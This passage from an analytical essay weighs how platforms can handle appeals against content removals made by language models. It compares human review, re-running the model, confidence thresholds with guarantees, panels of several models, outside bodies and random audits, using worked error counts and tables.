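An independent reviewer who is right 85% of the time would correct 340 of the wrong removals and wrongly restore 90 posts, leaving 150 wrong outcomes. This result depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the model. A second model might make different mistakes in some cases, but a person who just approves the first model's verdict repeats its mistakes.

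Such deference is a serious risk. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, a single wrong suggestion misled more than half of the people who saw it. If a reviewer approves half of the removals without reading the appeals and judges 85% of the rest correctly, the process corrects 170 wrong removals instead of 340.

Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the model's, or see arguments for both sides. A platform can measure how often reviewers defer to the model by including test cases that the model is known to have got wrong. Huang (2024) adds in *Content Moderation by LLM* that reviewers need training and separate sources for checking a model's factual claims.

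### Sending unstable verdicts to people

Instability can be a useful warning, although it is no use as an appeal. Before removing a flagged post, a platform could have the model judge it under several equivalent wordings of the policy and send it to a person if the verdict changes under any of them.

The extra computing is cheap if the platform tests only flagged posts. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 cost about $12,000 per million random Bluesky posts and flagged about 33,000 of them. Testing each flagged post against four rewrites of the policy would add about 132,000 verdicts and cost about $1,600. Annotators would also have to check the rewrites whenever the policy changed. For a policy as long as Meta's, each annotator would have to compare four rewrites, each about 26,000 words long, with the original.

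Human review costs much more. If 20% of the flagged posts flipped, reviewers would get 6,600 cases per million posts. Huang cites estimates of 10 to 30 seconds for an ordinary moderator's decision, so reviewing these cases would take 18 to 55 hours. If reviewers spent five minutes on each case to consider the context, it would take 550 hours. At Bluesky's volume of about 3.7 million posts a day, these longer reviews would be full-time work for roughly 250 people.

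This method also misses any error the model makes under every version of the policy. Rewording the policy can't supply a fact that is missing from the post, so the model might remove the joke about Dana's sourdough all five times. Llama 3 was similarly consistent in Tiwari's experiment, although its scores were far from those people gave.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 appealed removals were wrong, and the platform sends an appeal to a person only if a rewrite flips the model's verdict. If rewrites flip 10% of both right and wrong verdicts, only 40 of the 400 wrong removals reach a person.

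| How the platform handles 1,000 appeals | Wrong removals corrected | Posts wrongly restored | Wrong outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Runs the same model again | 12 | 18 | 406 |
| Gives a person only the verdicts that flip | 34 | 9 | 375 |
| Gives an independent reviewer every case | 340 | 90 | 150 |

When a model gives different verdicts on the same case, there is good reason to involve a person before anyone appeals, but a stable verdict doesn't justify refusing human review on appeal.

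### Thresholds with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a more rigorous way to decide when to trust a model. Their method accepts a verdict only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold λ, chosen so that:

P(verdict matches the human majority, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the share of disagreement the user will tolerate. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the chosen threshold is too low.

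To find λ, the researchers use a calibration set of cases that people have already judged. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the model disagrees with people on cases above it, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before that limit exceeds α.

The method also needs a good measure of confidence, and the obvious ones work badly. On one set of chatbot answers, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its own verdict differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model how confident it was worked no better. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of one human annotator's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This cut the gap to under 10 points.

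If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one, and if no model is, the system gives no verdict. In one test, models picked the better of two summaries, and the target was 90% agreement with people. The system judged 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, each with a different random split of the data. GPT-4 never reached 90% when it had to judge every case.

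These were judgments about the quality of text, and the method would need some changes for moderation. Calibrating on ordinary posts would be almost useless, because even a program that never flags anything would pass. A platform would have to calibrate on flagged or appealed posts. To guarantee 95% agreement with δ at 10%, it would need at least 45 human-judged cases above the threshold with no disagreements, and more if there were any. It would need a separate set of cases for each rule and language it wanted to cover.

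The guarantee also applies only to new cases that resemble the calibration set, so it could fail after a model update or when new slang appears. What it guarantees is agreement with people who saw the same material. If those people didn't know that Dana and her friend were close, they might confidently make the same mistake as the model.

### Panels of different models

Different models give more independent votes than one model run with several prompts. If three models are each wrong in about 15% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong in only about 6%. The platform could also send every split vote to a person.

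But models often make the same errors. Suppose the same 10% of cases mislead all three models because a necessary fact is missing, and the rest of their errors are unrelated. The majority is then wrong about nearly 11% of cases. Most of those wrong decisions are unanimous, so there is no split vote to alert a person. Kath and colleagues also cite a warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model's outlook shapes moderation everywhere. Even models from different companies may share a lot of training data and assumptions.

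Models on a panel can argue a case as well as vote on it. Kath and colleagues describe a system in which one model prosecutes, another defends and a third decides, and report that it improves decisions on ambiguous content. A platform could keep the prosecuting and defending models and let a human reviewer decide. The reviewer would see both sides, which helped people notice wrong advice in the German experiment.

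### Outside review and matching cases

A person who loses the appeal should be able to go to an outside body, and that body needs the disputed content and the saved record. Appeals Centre Europe had to decide most of its disputes by default because platforms hadn't supplied the content.

An outside body can hear only a small share of cases, but it can find causes of wrong decisions that the platform missed or ignored. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the Board with being meaningfully independent of Meta, exposing processes that outsiders couldn't see, and bringing about real reforms to Meta's moderation.

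Each successful appeal should also prompt a search for other people affected by the same mistake. Meta reversed 210 removals of the Colombian cartoon on appeal while leaving the image in its matching bank. A language model has no such entry to delete, but the saved record can be used to find the other people affected.

Suppose several appeals reveal that version 14 of a prompt left out the exception for joking. The platform can list all the harassment removals made under version 14, run those posts again with the corrected prompt, have people check a sample, and restore the posts that now pass. Running the model again makes sense here because the prompt has changed. The search should include posts by people who never appealed or who appealed and lost, and the platform should cancel any strikes given for the restored posts.

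Finding other posts affected by the same error is harder if the prompt was right and the model misread a phrase. The platform could then search for similar posts, but a person should check them, because the same words can be a joke in one place and a threat in another.

### Bad-faith appeals and cost

While the EU was negotiating the Digital Services Act, Keller warned in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022) that spammers and trolls file enormous numbers of groundless appeals. These appeals waste reviewers' time and can also increase the number of wrong decisions. If only 100 of 1,000 appeals are justified, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time corrects 85 wrong removals but wrongly restores 135 posts, so the number of wrong outcomes rises from 100 to 150. At that accuracy, review reduces errors only if more than 15% of appeals are justified.

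This count treats a restored scam and a deleted joke as equally bad, which a platform may not want. The count is still a good reason to filter out mass appeals and to require a second opinion before restoring dangerous content. The filter should be based on behaviour, such as one network of accounts sending thousands of identical appeals. If the original model filtered out appeals that seemed weak, it would be judging its own verdicts again.

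Cost is a less convincing objection to human review of appeals for the largest companies. 凤凰网科技 reports that replacing human moderators with language models could save Meta billions of dollars a year. If a careful human review cost $5, one billion dollars would pay for 200 million reviews, more than the 165 million decisions that users of all platforms in the EU contested in the Digital Services Act's first two years.

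Smaller platforms are less able to afford appeals. Keller notes that they can avoid the expense by moderating less, which would leave more abuse online. There is little public evidence on running costs, since only four of the 14 moderation works in Gabani's survey reported anything about speed, cost or efficiency.

### Whether a person has to decide

Neumann and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that language models can't take responsibility for what they do and so should only assist human decisions or supplement people's deliberation.

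Applying this to every removal would be extremely expensive. Keller puts YouTube's removals of comments alone at about four billion a year. At 30 seconds each, they would take 33 million hours, a year's work for more than 18,000 people. Much of the material is presumably spam. The argument from responsibility doesn't require applying this to every removal, because a company can be held responsible for what its software does.

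The argument is stronger for appeals, because someone who has given a reason why the decision is wrong needs an answer from a person who can make an exception or get the rule changed. Neumann and colleagues also warn that volunteer moderators who stop applying the rules lose expertise that their community depends on. The same could happen to paid staff, and a platform that automated every first decision might eventually have few people left who could review those decisions well.

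Meta divides the work according to the stakes, and promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals a disabled account. This puts human effort where a mistake does the most harm. But the promise doesn't cover ordinary content removals, and many minor ones can lead to a disabled account. A person might therefore confirm a ban based on several removals that no person has checked. The promise would protect users better if the reviewer could reopen each removal.

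An appeals process also depends on having enough staff. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff, and said that wrongly moderated users find it harder to get help. Meta disputes this, saying that users can appeal and that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people. But that comparison covers enforcement decisions, and isn't evidence that the systems can recognise their own mistakes on appeal.

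### Models at the first stage of an appeal

Kath and colleagues, drawing on Huang, suggest that a conversational model could handle the start of an appeal by explaining the decision, asking the user for context or a rebuttal, and summarising the answers for a human reviewer. This could help people who don't know which facts matter. For example, a model might ask Dana's friend how the two know each other, while a form with a blank box would not.

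When a model discusses an appeal with the user and summarizes it for reviewers, the summary is the weakest part of the process. A model that has classified a post as harassment may leave out the detail that would clear it, so reviewers should also get the user's own words. Users should also be able to appeal without talking to the model, since it could persuade them to drop a good appeal.

A platform could go further and let a second model grant appeals but not reject them. Suppose this model and the people who hear the remaining appeals are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Of the 1,000 appeals, the model grants 430 and passes the other 570 to people.

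| | People hear all 1,000 appeals | A second model can grant appeals first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals that people hear | 1,000 | 570 |
| Wrong removals corrected | 340 | 391 |
| Posts wrongly restored | 90 | 167 |

Human reviewers' workload falls by 43%, and nine innocent users lose their appeals instead of 60, but the process also restores 77 more posts that broke the rules. That may be acceptable for rude comments but not for threats or scams. Abusers would also soon learn which explanations the model accepts.

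### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang argues that moderation has to be legitimate as well as accurate, because a platform must justify its power over what people say. In easy cases, Huang thinks this means the platform should be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, where people may never agree on the answer, it should give good reasons and let users take part.

A case can be hard because the facts are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or the wording of a rule defeats its purpose. Huang gives the example "William is such a Cheesehead." An American may read it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may think of an insult from the Second World War.

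In Huang's workflow, older classifiers handle the easy categories, and a language model screens the rest for hard cases. The screening relies on the model's confidence or on disagreement between the model and a person, though Huang acknowledges that models tend to be overconfident. People decide the hard cases and any appeals, while the model supplies background and drafts explanations. Experts take the most important cases and those where the user is still dissatisfied.

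To show how common hard cases are in law, Huang counts 43 free-speech decisions by the US Supreme Court over twenty years, 26 of them with dissents. But the Court mainly takes disputed cases, so this doesn't mean most speech questions lack an agreed answer.

Huang's claim that accuracy matters less in hard cases is convincing when values conflict, but less so when a fact is missing. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it for its historical importance. No further fact about the photograph would have settled whether protecting children or informing the public should come first. By contrast, the post by Dana's friend is hard to judge only until someone learns that the two are friends, and then there is a right answer.

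Judging a process by its explanations is also dangerous. Huang cites research in which models wrote good explanations for difficult cases once people had told them the outcome, and sees this as a way to save labour. But a model that can justify whichever outcome it is given can make a wrong decision look legitimate. Huang agrees that a convincing but misleading explanation isn't a valid justification, so somebody still has to check whether the decision was right.

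Huang's most useful addition may be the concept of system accuracy, which includes how fairly errors are distributed. Even a system that is 99.99% accurate would be worrying if most of its errors affected gay people or racial minorities. An appeals process should therefore report its results by language and, where the data allow, by group.

### Auditing the system

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern moderation. Douek thinks regulators wrongly picture platforms as something like courts, and so concentrate on reviewing single decisions afterwards when they should pay more attention to choices made before any particular case arises. A review in Jotwell sums this up as learning from administrative law instead of the courts.

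When a language model enforces a policy given to it as a prompt, the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the handling of unreadable answers can each affect more people than reviewers could hear appeals from in a year. Many of those people never appeal. Keller says that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men, and suggests that reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer outcomes.

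Random samples yield fewer errors per review, though. At Facebook's recent precision of about 91%, a sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 90 wrong ones, compared with 400 in the assumed set of appeals. Audits also need more accurate reviewing than appeals do. Reviewers who were right 85% of the time would judge about 21% of the sampled removals wrong when only 9% were, so several people would have to judge each post.

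An audit also can't supply the context that a user has. Auditors who read the joke about Dana's sourdough without its history might well uphold the model's removal of it. Her friend's appeal adds the missing fact, and many similar appeals would show the platform what its model can't determine from a post alone.

A platform with enough staff for 1,000 careful reviews a day could use 900 for appeals and 100 for randomly chosen removals. After a month, it could estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point from the 3,000 sampled removals, if the reviewers judged them correctly. If an edit to the prompt doubled the error rate from 9% to 18%, the sample would probably reveal the increase within a week, even if nobody appealed.
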